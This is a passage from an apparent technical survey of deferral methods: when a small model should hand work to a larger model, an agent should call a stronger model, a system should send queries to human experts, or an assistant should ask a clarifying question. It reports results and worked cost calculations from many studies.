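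Shen and colleagues compared Co-LLM with random switching, fixed labels and the more confident model. Zheng and colleagues compared CITER with Co-LLM, and *RelayLLM* used CITER and random routing as baselines. Fu and colleagues found that tokens that change the reasoning have an average entropy 3.8 times that of other tokens. Removing the small model's output scores from the router's inputs lowered R2R's accuracy on AIME from 55% to 47%. Uncertainty clearly helps the router, but we don't know how well it would work alone.

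Two results suggest that a better trigger than small-model confidence is possible. In speculative cascades, the rule that uses both models' probabilities beat the threshold on the small model's confidence. Ye and colleagues found that disagreement between the two models worked better as a trigger than the small model's entropy. But both triggers need the large model's probabilities, so these results show only how much a learned trigger could improve on small-model confidence.

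FutureBridge suggests that the simple baseline is strong. It uses an untrained trigger that calls the large model when entropy is above the 99th percentile of its values on validation problems, up to eight times per answer. With that threshold, even letting the large model choose from the small model's candidates, as in *Select to Think*, raised average accuracy from 37.3% to 49.1%.

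## Deferring partway through a long solution or task

Suppose the shop's assistant has to process a return. It finds the order, checks the returns policy, creates a shipping label and issues the refund. Researchers call a model an agent when it sees the result of each action before choosing the next. If the assistant picks the wrong order at the start, every later step will be wrong too. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it finishes only 55% of its 30-step tasks.

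It is also harder to tell how much one call to the large model helped. A call at step 4 may rescue the task, or it may make no difference because the small model makes a new mistake at step 9. The outcome is only clear at the end. Waiting before calling gives more evidence about whether the small model will succeed, but each extra step uses compute and may do damage.

### Continue, stop or call for help

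Statisticians call this an optimal stopping problem. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, applies it to a small model that can hand its work to a large one. Let b be the estimated probability that the small model will succeed if it finishes alone. Each further step costs κ, handing over costs γ, a wrong answer costs L, and the large model is right with probability q. Shaikh's system can't stop without an answer, but it is easy to add that option at a cost of s. The lowest expected cost from step t onwards is then

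V_t(b) = min{ s, γ + (1 − q)L, κ + E[V_{t+1}(b′)] },

where b′ is the estimate after the next step. The three terms are the costs of stopping, calling for help and continuing. After the last step, (1 − b)L replaces the third term, because all that remains is the risk that the small model's answer is wrong.

A simpler rule compares calling now with finishing alone. With n steps left, it calls when

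q − b > (γ − nκ)/L.

This is the earlier rule, p₂ − p₁ > c, with the compute saved by not finishing subtracted from the cost of the call.

The simpler rule ignores the value of waiting. Take L = 1, q = 0.90, γ = 0.15 and κ = 0.01, with one step left and b = 0.70. Calling now has an expected cost of 0.25 and finishing alone 0.31, so a system following the rule calls. But suppose the last step is a check that will move b to either 0.95 or 0.45, with equal probability. The average of b is still 0.70, but if the system waits for the check, it can keep the answer in the first case and call in the second, which lowers the expected cost to 0.16.

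In Shaikh's 40-step simulation, the simpler rule handed over 62% of queries at the first step and reached 93.4% accuracy with compute use of 0.129 per query. Solving the full problem raised accuracy to 96.0% and lowered compute use to 0.111. A tuned constant threshold on b reached 95.8% with the same compute, so the full solution was only 0.2 percentage points more accurate.

The quality of the estimate mattered far more. When Shaikh gave 30% of the failing queries the same signals as successful ones, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The system also deferred less often, because these queries looked likely to succeed.

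### Estimating success while the model writes

Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, study the choice between continuing and abstaining. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and abstaining earns r. At every token, a probe uses the model's hidden state to estimate the chance that the final answer will be right. The system abstains as soon as the estimate falls below r. The researchers train the probe on the model's finished solutions, labeling every position by whether the final answer was right.

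The system abstains on 90% of the questions, and the table shows its accuracy on the rest. The best baseline decides whether to abstain either before the model starts or at one fixed position in the solution.

| Problems | Model | No abstention | Best baseline | Dynamic abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OlympiadBench (competition maths) | Phi-3 | 16% | 34% | 64% |
| OlympiadBench (competition maths) | Qwen2.5 | 43% | 75% | 91% |

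On the easier GSM8K problems, the models' accuracy was 87% and 88% without abstention. It rose to 92% with 10% abstention and to 99% with 90% abstention. The 92% result is less impressive than it looks, because roughly half of the answers withheld to reach it would have been right.

Stopping usually happened in the first half of the solution. At 10% abstention, the method saved 63% to 86% of the tokens that abstaining before the model starts would save. Davidov and colleagues did not compare it with a threshold on the finished answer, so the experiment doesn't show how much accuracy stopping early loses. The rule doesn't account for the value of waiting, and it can abandon a solution that would have recovered.

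An operator can set r to the value of calling a large model, but a constant r, like Shaikh's constant q, doesn't account for the large model doing worse on hard problems. In a test on 257 Python tasks, a large model solved 80.9% of the tasks overall but only 55.7% of those a small model failed.

For that test, Shaikh used Qwen2.5-Coder models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Shaikh computed the estimate b from the small model's token entropy, log-probability and lead of the first-choice token over the second, each averaged over the text so far. Averaging mattered because, partway through, the entropy of individual tokens was briefly higher in correct solutions than in failing ones. The AUROC of b rose from 0.51 near the start to 0.76 at the end, so a system that stops early has to act on weaker evidence.

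With a constant threshold of 0.5, the system handed over 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through. It solved 74.7% of all tasks, compared with 62.3% for the small model alone and about 69% for handing over the same share at random. It generated 0.98 times as many tokens as the small model alone, while a threshold on finished answers needed 1.41 times as many for the same accuracy.

These figures count tokens from both models equally. When tokens are weighted by model size, handing over early takes roughly 1.9 times as much computation as using the small model alone, and waiting takes roughly 2.9 times as much, assuming the deferred tasks are about as long as the others. The test used only one pair of models and didn't try the full stopping rule.

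### Thresholds on an agent's next action

*ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) applies a threshold to each of an agent's actions. The small model first reasons about the situation and then picks an action. If the average negative log-probability of the action's tokens is above the threshold, the large model reasons from scratch and picks the action instead. The small model takes over again at the next step.

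The researchers tested scoring the action against scoring the reasoning on 2,411 steps that GPT-5.2 had labelled as helpful or unhelpful, and chose the action based on the results. Mean token entropy had an AUROC of 0.71 on the action and 0.60 on the reasoning. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.67 on the action.

ALFWorld is a set of text-based household tasks, such as finding a mug, cleaning it and putting it on a shelf. The small model, Qwen3-80B, completed 68.3% of tasks alone. With GPT-5.2 choosing about 15% of the actions, it completed 80.8%, slightly more than the 78.3% that GPT-5.2 completed alone. The 400 tasks cost $16 this way, compared with $45 for GPT-5.2 alone. Calling GPT-5.2 about as often but at random steps gave 77.0%, so less than a third of the improvement came from choosing when to call it.

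One reason may be that the calls on ALFWorld clustered late in the task, because the small model became less certain the longer it pursued a bad approach. Piatrashyn and colleagues also set the threshold on runs without any help, so they could not account for how a call changes later steps. High uncertainty shows that an action is hard to choose, but it may come too late to identify the earlier mistake that made it hard.

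*TACIT-Switch* (2026), which learns when to switch to a stronger model, tests the timing of the switch on 34 ALFWorld tasks. The strong model finished 21 tasks when it took over at the recommended step, 23 when it took over three steps earlier, and 18 when it took over three steps later. These differences are only a few tasks, but they are consistent with later switching hurting performance.

*Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) adds a second threshold that limits how long the small model reasons before each action. When a probe detects that the choice of action has settled, the system stops the reasoning and scores the action as ReDAct does. The two thresholds affect each other because long reasoning can make the model overconfident in a wrong action, while cutting it short raises uncertainty and leads to more calls to the large model.

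The researchers therefore calibrate the thresholds together:

1. Choose a minimum success rate and a maximum share of steps to defer.
2. Run every candidate pair of thresholds on a set of calibration tasks.
3. Keep the pairs that pass statistical tests for both limits, with a correction for the number of pairs.
4. Choose the pair that uses the fewest reasoning tokens on the device.

The chosen pair meets both limits on average with at least 90% probability, if future tasks come from the same distribution as the calibration tasks.

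On GSM8K, joint calibration reached 89.0% accuracy with 18 reasoning tokens per problem on the device, while calibrating only the deferral threshold gave 86.4% with 173 tokens. But joint calibration deferred 26% of problems, compared with 8% for threshold calibration. Since the cloud model wrote 741 reasoning tokens per problem on average, the extra calls added about 128 tokens from a model twice as large. Joint calibration therefore probably increased the system's total computation, even though it reduced the device's share.

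On Python tasks, joint calibration solved 71.4% with 35% deferred, but the small model alone solved 71.9% when it could reason at full length. Deferring therefore only made up for the accuracy lost by cutting the reasoning short. On GSM8K, the simpler method of stopping after 80 tokens regardless of the probe gave 93.3% accuracy with 16% deferred, while using the probe gave 91.3% with 22% deferred in the same test. Joint calibration may be more useful on tasks with several steps, since Farzaneh and Simeone report that it succeeded more often than deferral calibration alone on two of them.

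### How Sibyl learns when to call the cloud

*Sibyl* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains the small model itself, in three stages, to decide when to defer. It adds "call the cloud" to the agent's actions. When the agent chooses it, a cloud model receives the task history and returns one action, and the small model continues from there.

In the first stage, the small model learns to act alone. It imitates the cloud model's actions and then trains with reinforcement learning, helped by short lessons drawn from its own attempts.

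The second stage searches for states where one cloud action would have changed the outcome:

1. Collect tasks that the small model fails.
2. At selected states in each failed attempt, ask the cloud model for an action.
3. If it differs from the small model's action, return to that state, take the cloud's action and let the small model finish alone.
4. If the task now succeeds, label that state "call the cloud".

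Fine-tuning on these examples, mixed with successful attempts that made no calls, teaches the agent to ask for help. Some labels may reflect luck, because the search doesn't check whether the small model would have succeeded on a second try without the cloud's action.

The third stage is reinforcement learning with eight attempts at each task. The credit for a call is

(R − average of all attempts) + 0.5 · (R − average at this state) + 0.25 · (average after calling here − average after acting alone here),

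where R is the attempt's final reward. Suppose four of the eight attempts succeed. Six pass through the same state, where all three that call the cloud succeed and one of the three that act alone does. A call in a successful attempt gets 0.50 + 0.17 + 0.17 = 0.83, while the successful attempt that acted alone gets 0.67. The last term applies only to calls, and only when some other attempt acted alone from exactly the same state.

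The reward does not penalize calls to the cloud, although the paper's stated objective does. During training, a call that makes no difference to success therefore does not lower the reward. The researchers rely on the small model learning from the cloud's actions so that it needs fewer calls later.

The main tests pair a small model of 0.6 billion parameters with Qwen3.7-Max in the cloud. Besides ALFWorld, they include WebShop, a simulated shop where the agent must find and buy a product that fits a description. Sibyl succeeded on 95.2% of ALFWorld tasks with 0.8 cloud calls per task, and on 80.4% of WebShop tasks with 3.9. The abstract presents these success rates as margins over other methods, but the actual margins are much smaller. The table compares Sibyl with the best small model that learned from cloud data but made no cloud calls during testing.

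| Small model | Environment | Best without calls | Sibyl | Margin | Calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | ALFWorld | 91.7% | 95.2% | +3.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 billion | WebShop | 80.6% | 80.4% | −0.2 | 3.9 |
| 1.7 billion | ALFWorld | 92.0% | 97.4% | +5.4 | 0.3 |
| 1.7 billion | WebShop | 77.3% | 84.6% | +7.3 | 0.2 |

With nearly four calls per task on WebShop, the smaller model had no increase in complete successes, but its score, which also gives credit for partly suitable purchases, rose from 86.7 to 90.7. The larger model gained more with very few calls, so its results are better evidence for the method.

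### Better acting or better-timed calls

Most of Sibyl's success comes from improving the model's own actions. Before training, the 0.6-billion-parameter model succeeded on under 1% of tasks in both environments. After the first stage, it reached 90.0% on ALFWorld and 60.8% on WebShop without any calls. The later stages raised these figures to 94.3% and 80.2% in the same run. This further gain can't be credited to calls alone, because the third stage also trains the model's own actions. Testing the final model with calls blocked, as in the *RelayLLM* experiments, would separate the two effects, but Fang, Zhang and colleagues report no such test.

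In the reported results, Sibyl clearly beat random calls made about as often, so timing matters to some extent. The calls helped even though Qwen3.7-Max alone completed only 82.4% of ALFWorld tasks, fewer than the small model completed after its first stage.

In *Hera*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) isolate the effect of timing by training a separate router and leaving both models unchanged. The router first learns to call the cloud model wherever the two models would choose different actions. Reinforcement learning then compares attempts that reach the same state and trains the router to prefer whichever choice led to more success, or to fewer later calls if success was about equal.

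The table compares the three approaches on ALFWorld, with calls per task in brackets. Sibyl's figures come from the single run above, and its small model "alone" means the small model after the first stage.

| System | Small model alone | Random calls | Chosen calls | Large model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReDAct, threshold | 68.3% | 77.0% (3.7) | 80.8% (3.6) | 78.3% |
| Hera, trained router | 48.6% | 79.1% (14.5) | 86.1% (5.3) | 90.9% |
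| Sibyl, trained small model | 90.0% | not stated | 94.3% (0.8) | 82.4% |

The methods were tested with different models, tasks and step limits, so their success rates can't be used to rank them. Their gains over random calls are more informative. ReDAct beat random calling by 3.8 points with about the same number of calls, while Hera beat it by 7.0 points with roughly a third as many. Most of Hera's gain came from training on final outcomes. After training only on disagreements between the models, its router reached 79.9% with 10.6 calls, barely better than random.

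This is good evidence that a router for agents should learn from how the task ends. It doesn't show that such a router beats a threshold on the small model's token probabilities, because Zhang, Hu and colleagues did not test one. Sibyl's experiments also lack that baseline. Applying ReDAct's threshold to Sibyl's small model after the first stage, with 0.8 calls per task, would show how much the later training adds.

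## Sending queries to people

People are slower and less consistent than a large model, which answers in seconds, can take thousands of queries at once and is as good at the end of the day as at the start. They are also in shorter supply, and finding out in advance which queries they answer well is expensive. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, found only one suitable public set of chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI help, and it has just 324 images. A person may also see the model's draft before answering, which can help or mislead them.

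Researchers often simulate the expert or replay recorded answers to avoid the expense of querying people. Studies in which people answer the deferred queries live are rarer, and their results deserve more weight.

### Whether models escalate when they should

In the escalation tests by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju described earlier, the eight models predicted real decisions: whether a hotel guest kept a booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers judged a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. Each stated accuracy came from a hint in the prompt, for example that the lender had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. No escalated case went to a person, because the recorded decision served as the right answer.

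A model's implied threshold is the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time, according to a straight line through its choices.

| Family | Model | Implied threshold | Model | Implied threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 9B | 56% | 397B | 81% |
| GPT-5 | nano | 91% | mini | 53% |
| Llama | 3.3 70B | over 100% | 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Mistral | Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | Small 24B | 85% |

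A threshold over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate most predictions even if they were certain to be right. The prompts gave no costs, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But a shop that replaced one Qwen model with the other could send its staff far more cases with the same prompt.

To infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the accuracy hints. If a model then escalated as often as it had at a stated accuracy of 90%, they took 90% as its self-estimate. The average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while actual accuracy was between 75% and 80%. Self-estimates were too high in 201 of 304 comparisons, but those of Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5-mini were mostly too low. GPT-5-mini's average self-estimate of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78% only because large errors cancelled out. Its self-estimates were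 up to 38 points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments. All these estimates are rough because some models' escalation rates did not fall steadily as the stated accuracy rose.

The next test penalized a wrong action four times as heavily as escalating, so the correct confidence threshold for acting was 75%. The table shows how often the models chose correctly between acting and escalating.

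| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Hint and costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Hint and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Hint, costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

For Qwen, neither change helped much alone. Reasoning made its predictions more accurate, but it also escalated less.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then fine-tuned Qwen on worked calculations. The model reads the accuracy from the hint, multiplies the error rate by the cost ratio and escalates if the result is above 1. At 70% accuracy and a ratio of 4, for example, the result is 1.2, so it escalates. The trained model made almost no mistakes, even on the film ratings, which were not in its training data.

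Without the hint, it made the right choice only about 84% of the time. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. A model that always assumed 80% would act at cost ratios of 2 and 4 and escalate at 8, 10, 20 and 50, whatever the query. That works at ratios where the same choice is right for nearly every query. At a ratio of 4, where the right choice depends more on the query, the trained model was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

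So the training taught the model to apply a cost rule that a one-line program could apply, but not to judge how likely its answers were to be right. An operator still needs a good confidence score from another source.

### When every deferral lengthens the queue

The penalty for requesting a review also depends on how many other queries are waiting. *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, from October 2026, models a system that either keeps the language model's answer or adds the query to an expert's queue. Its experiments assign a penalty of 1 to a wrong answer, 0.25 to a review, and 0.03 per round to each waiting query. The expert has a 35% chance of finishing a review in any round.

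The system should defer when the model's chance of being wrong exceeds the penalty for the review plus the penalty for the extra waiting. If b queries are already queued in the last round, a new one adds an average of (b + 1)/0.35 − 1 rounds of waiting after that round.

| Queries already waiting | Cost of extra waiting | Total cost of deferring | Defer if accuracy is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 69% |
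| 5 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 27% |

An answer with a 50% chance of being right should therefore go to the expert if the queue is empty, but straight to the customer if five queries are waiting. In earlier rounds, a deferral can also delay queries that the system defers later, so the threshold is never higher than 69%.

The system must also learn how accurate the model is at each confidence level, but it gets feedback on an answer only if it defers the query and the expert finishes the review. Suppose the first two reviewed answers at some confidence level are right, but 40% of later ones would be wrong. A system that relied on those two reviews would keep every later answer at that level and never get the reviews needed to correct its estimate. The paper's method instead uses a cautious lower estimate of accuracy, so it defers more at first and collects the reviews it needs, though it defers less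 when the queue is long.

The experiments simulated 100,000 rounds with small Qwen models, using agreement among 20 sampled answers as the confidence score. On medical exam questions, Qwen3-4B was right only 79% of the time even when all its samples agreed. A system that treated the agreement rate as the probability of being right had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best learning method. On two sets of maths problems, where agreement was more informative, the same system was competitive with the basic learning method. The simulated experts were always right, however long they had been working.

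### Experts whose reliability changes

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) drops the assumption that the expert is equally reliable all day, so the expert's chance of being right, p₂, depends on the time as well as the query. The paper cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning but 71.7% in the late morning.

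They trained two kinds of deferral rule. One has a separate output for each point in the work session. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier cases, and its inputs include whether the expert's last known answer was right. The main test used simulated experts who labelled photographs, and their accuracy rose and fell like that of three real annotators. The table shows the accuracy of the whole system.

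| Deferral rule | Annotator 454 | Annotator 1004 | Annotator 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores time | 90.4% | 91.5% | 93.9% |
| Separate output for each time | 93.8% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| Recurrent network | 93.7% | 93.7% | 94.8% |

The recurrent network lost at most 0.36 points when it got no feedback on the expert's answers, so most of its gain came from knowing how the expert's accuracy usually changes over time. A shop whose staff reliably make more mistakes late in a shift might get much of the benefit by changing its deferral threshold with the time of day. Feedback helped more when the expert's accuracy dropped unexpectedly, but even then it added at most 0.58 points.

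When Mou and colleagues replayed the annotators' real answers, the recurrent network beat the rule that ignores time by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, but the last gain was too small to distinguish from chance. The accuracy curves came from those same answers, so the test does not show that the annotators would follow the same pattern in another session. The rules also improved results on chest X-rays, but the researchers had exaggerated the simulated radiologist's fatigue to make the methods easier to compare.

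A system that rarely defers also can't detect when a tired expert has recovered. Occasional extra deferrals would solve this but would require more reviews.

### Choosing what the expert sees

The best expert can depend on what information the system provides, so Montreuil and colleagues' system chooses the expert and any extra information together, before seeing that information. Suppose employee A makes mistakes on 20% of refund queries alone and 18% with the customer's order history, while employee B makes mistakes on 25% alone and 8% with the history. If fetching the history adds a penalty of 0.05 to the error rate, A's lowest total is 0.20, without the history, and B's is 0.13, with it. The system should choose B with the history, even though B makes more mistakes than A without it.

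Buying every kind of information for every training example would be expensive. Montreuil and colleagues therefore predict whether one reference expert, given no extra information, will be wrong. They then estimate how often each other option fails when the reference expert is right and when it is wrong. Examples with missing information still help to train the first prediction. On a fact-checking task, this method lowered the average loss, including fees, slightly, from 0.584 with a standard surrogate to 0.576. The experts in this task were language models.

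When the expert is a person, the extra information is often the AI's own answer. Sun and colleagues' system chooses among three options for reading an X-ray: the AI, a radiologist, or a radiologist who can see the AI's output. On the 324 images, the AI was right 92.0% of the time, the radiologists 91.9%, and the radiologists with AI help 92.3%. By choosing among the three, the system reached 97.5% while sending 38% of cases to radiologists. Choosing only between the AI and unaided radiologists gave no improvement.

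The 97.5% needs confirmation because it is a very large gain for such a simple rule. One version reached it using only the name of the condition, so it must have picked the same option for every suspected fracture, for example. The readings came from real radiologists, but Sun and colleagues pooled up to ten of them into one "expert", and no radiologist worked with the system. The system also beat every baseline on two larger datasets, but the researchers simulated both the AI's readings and the AI-assisted ones in those tests.

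People can accept bad advice, as a study of working clinicians shows. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reviewed 1,469 records from 16 clinics in Kenya whose record system included a language model. The model made harmful recommendations in 115 cases, and 67 of these appeared in the final notes. In 118 cases, though, a risk in the clinician's first notes was gone from the final version.

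People also reject good advice. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a randomised trial, experts reviewed 1,000 of the model's most serious alerts and rated 92% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. But clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and ignored it in 23%. The experts considered 72% of the clinicians' decisions unjustified.

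### Correcting the expert's answer

Most deferral systems use the expert's answer unchanged. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) lets the system adjust it. Suppose the true value is equally likely to be 0.3 above or 0.3 below the system's own forecast, and an expert's forecast is always 0.2 too high. The squared errors are 0.09 for the system and 0.04 for the expert. If the expert charges 0.06, the total loss from asking is 0.10, so the system should use its own forecast. If the system can subtract 0.2 from the expert's answer, the total loss from asking falls to 0.06, so it should ask the expert.

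The system has to learn this correction from the expert answers it pays for. While the correction is still poor, the system may wrongly judge a useful expert too expensive, and if it stops asking, the correction can't improve. Montreuil and colleagues' method therefore allows for errors in the correction when deciding whether to ask again.

The system had a lower total cost than seven methods that used answers unchanged, on all four forecasting datasets. On weather data from Jena, its cost was 3.73, compared with 4.02 for the best alternative. The experts were forecasting models or simulated sensors, and the system always learned the true value afterwards, whereas a shop rarely learns what the ideal reply would have been. A written reply also has no constant error to subtract.

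### Handing over written work

*Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (Strong, Men and Noble, 2024) describes a guided deferral system in which a language model reads spinal MRI reports and decides whether particular kinds of narrowing are present. When the model is uncertain, it passes the case to a person, along with its best reason for the diagnosis, its best reason against, a conclusion and a probability.

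Twenty biomedical researchers, none of them spine specialists, tried the system on the 30 most uncertain of 540 cases. They answered first and saw the model's guidance only if its answer differed from theirs. All 20 became more accurate with guidance, and on average they did better than the model alone. Whether they changed their answer depended on whether the model was right, so they were not simply deferring to it.

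This is encouraging, but the guidance also told participants that the model disagreed with them. Strong and colleagues did not test whether telling them that alone would have helped as much as the written reasons. The final answers were also limited to yes or no.

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a system that gives a doctor longer text to review. Google's medical AI, AMIE, asks the patient about their symptoms and history but must not give individual medical advice. It then writes a clinical note and a draft message to the patient with a diagnosis and plan. The doctor can edit both and send the message, or arrange to speak to the patient.

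The researchers compared AMIE with early-career doctors, and with nurse practitioners and physician assistants, in 60 scenarios with actors as patients. Everyone worked under the same restriction on advice, and experienced doctors reviewed the results. AMIE took better histories and wrote better notes than either group, and its work led to better final decisions. Doctors also reviewed AMIE's work in less time than complete consultations had taken in an earlier study.

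The comparison probably favours AMIE, because clinicians are not used to taking a history without giving advice. Vedadi and colleagues say the study likely underestimates the clinicians. It also doesn't test a deferral rule, because every case went to a doctor.

### A field experiment in customer service

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test with working staff, covering 647 customer-service workers and 680,676 chats on Alibaba's shopping site Taobao in August 2024. A randomly chosen group of workers supervised an AI agent that handled standard problems, which made up less than 10% of chats. They answered the other chats themselves. The remaining workers handled all their chats without the agent.

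An algorithm passed a chat to the worker if the agent couldn't solve the problem or the customer became frustrated. Workers could also take over whenever they chose. The agent shortened chats and had little effect on how often customers came back with the same problem, but it substantially lowered ratings for the chats it was allowed to handle.

Workers maintained the quality of service when they took over because of a technical problem, but were less successful with frustrated customers. They sent those customers fewer messages and did less to find information or offer solutions. When workers stepped in on their own initiative, often before the customer was very upset, they put in more effort and ratings fell less. Wang and colleagues conclude that early intervention is essential. That is plausible, but they randomised only who got the agent and not when workers took over, so the chats that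 workers chose to take over may have been easier.

If timing matters, frustration is a poor trigger for deferral, because by the time it appears, the person taking over can help less. Frustration may also be hard to recognise. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports that a language-model agent decided whether to hand customers over with more than 90% precision and recall, but the paper's automated evaluation agreed with human ratings only about 60% of the time on qualities such as empathy and frustration.

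The Taobao workers who supervised the agent also gave more attention to the chats it could not handle, switching away from them less often and for less time, and service on those chats improved. Over all chats, service was faster and quality did not change materially, so evaluating only the agent's own chats would have made the system look worse than it was.

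## Asking the user a clarifying question instead of answering

Sometimes the customer is best placed to resolve a query. If someone with two open orders writes "When will my refund arrive?", a larger model can't tell which order they mean any better than the small one can. The system can ask, but answering takes the customer some effort.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A model's replies may vary because it lacks the answer or because the request has several readings. Suppose we sample ten replies to a question about how long a refund takes, and five give three days while the other five give ten days. This split could occur when the customer has a single order and the model has no information about how long their bank takes. It could also occur when the customer has two orders and doesn't specify which one they mean, even if the model has the correct time for each refund.

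Semantic entropy is 1 bit for both customers, because it only measures how widely the answers spread. In theory it splits into two parts:

H(answer) = I(answer; reading) + H(answer | reading).

The first part is the uncertainty that would disappear if the model knew which reading the customer meant, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain. The two parts are 0 and 1 for the customer with one order, and 1 and 0 for the customer with two. If the model asked whenever the total passed a threshold, it would ask both customers which order they mean, but asking would not make its answer to the customer with one order more reliable. The model should instead send that customer's query to a better-informed helper or, if there is none, abstain.

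Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *CLAIM*, try to correct the mixed signal. They have several different language models answer a query, group the answers by meaning, and treat an entropy of 0.45 or more as a sign that the system should ask. They point out that this test flags some queries that get varied answers but are answerable under reasonable assumptions, and misses others that get the same answer from every model even though essential information is missing. For example, every model could answer about a customer's latest order when the customer hasn't said which order they mean. A separate model therefore judges whether the query is complete, and another settles disagreements.

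To choose a question, Yang and colleagues simulate a reply to each candidate, have the models answer again, and keep the question that lowers the entropy most. This step does separate the two kinds of uncertainty, because the answers to the first customer would vary just as much after the reply. It needs many model calls, so they use it only to build training data for a single model.

### What a question is worth

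The value of a question is the expected utility after the reply, minus the utility of answering now, minus the user's effort. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the customer means order A and a 30% chance that they mean order B. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so answering about order A scores 0.70 on average. If the reply settles which order it is, the system scores 1, so asking is worthwhile only if the customer's effort is less than 0.30, or 12 cents at the earlier rate of 40 cents a point. A large model with access to every refund date would still average only 0.70 without asking.

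The break-even effort changes with the circumstances.

| Situation | Answer now | After asking | Effort at which asking stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Model knows the date for only 80% of orders | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Only 80% of customers give a usable reply | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| A wrong answer costs 1 point | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| One reply can cover both orders and is worth 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

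The last row is easy to forget. The answer "Order A arrives on Tuesday and order B next week" is a little longer than the customer wanted, but it saves them from sending another message.

If the customer can correct a wrong answer, it is often better to answer first. Let k be the effort of writing one message and d the harm done by a wrong first answer. Asking always takes effort k, while answering first leads to a total loss of k + d, but only in the 30% of cases where the guess is wrong. Asking is therefore better when 0.3(k + d) > k, or when d is more than about 2.3 times k. Naming the wrong date in a chat may not do that much harm, but refunding the wrong order probably would.

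### Calculating the value at each turn

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, make this calculation during the conversation with a method called REVOIR. It needs no training. On ambiguous factual questions, it works as follows:

1. A language model lists five things the user might mean and gives each a weight.
2. It writes five possible questions and simulates a reply to each one under each reading.
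3. It updates the weights after each simulated reply, drafts an answer and scores it.
4. It asks the best question if the expected score, less the cost of the messages, is higher than the score for answering now.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. A language model graded the answers from 0 to 1. In the first test, the conversation ended with the answer, and in the second, a simulated user could correct the answer.

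| Method | Questions | Score | Questions and corrections | Score when users can correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| Prompt to reason, then ask or answer | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |
| Threshold on entropy over readings | 3.9 | 0.522 | 11.9 | 0.541 |
| REVOIR, smallest message budget | 1.9 | 0.537 | 2.2 | 0.564 |

The threshold is a strong baseline in one respect. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tuned its cut-off, and it used the same weighted list of readings as REVOIR, so it did not mix the two kinds of uncertainty. It still asked twice as many questions as REVOIR and scored slightly lower, because it keeps asking until the user's meaning is clear, even if the reply would not change the answer. The plain prompt scored about the same as REVOIR, so REVOIR's benefit on this model was that it asked fewer questions.

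When users could correct it, REVOIR asked fewer questions and relied more on corrections, as the calculation with k and d suggests it should. The total number of questions and corrections rose slightly at the smallest message budget but fell at larger ones, for example from 4.0 questions to 3.1 questions and corrections combined. Every other method that asked questions needed more help in total. The prompted model asked very few questions when the researchers raised GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort above "low", so more reasoning did not produce the same behaviour.

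One result supports the last row of the earlier table. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed the actors from several versions of the film. Direct answers like this outscored every method that asked questions. The grading did not penalise length, so we can't tell from the test whether users would prefer the list.

On a second task, planning meals for a user with hidden preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when its prompt included examples of other users. A model fine-tuned to ask questions asked about five times as many as REVOIR but satisfied 44% of the preferences.

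### Training signals for asking

REVOIR used about 10,600 tokens per conversation in the first test above, compared with 2,600 for the plain prompt. A trained model can decide in one pass whether to ask, but its training signal has to come from later in the conversation.

In *STaR-GATE* (2024), a model questions a simulated user and is fine-tuned to ask questions that make a good final answer more likely. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) object in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that this method scores whole conversations and doesn't show which question helped. A pointless question gets the same credit as a useful one in the same conversation.

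*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2025) changes how developers label preferences. Someone comparing a clarifying question with a direct answer may well prefer the answer, so the method simulates the turns that follow each reply and labels the reply by their outcome. In the refund example, guessing order A satisfies 70% of simulated customers, while asking satisfies all of them. CollabLLM applies the same idea to rewards for longer conversations.

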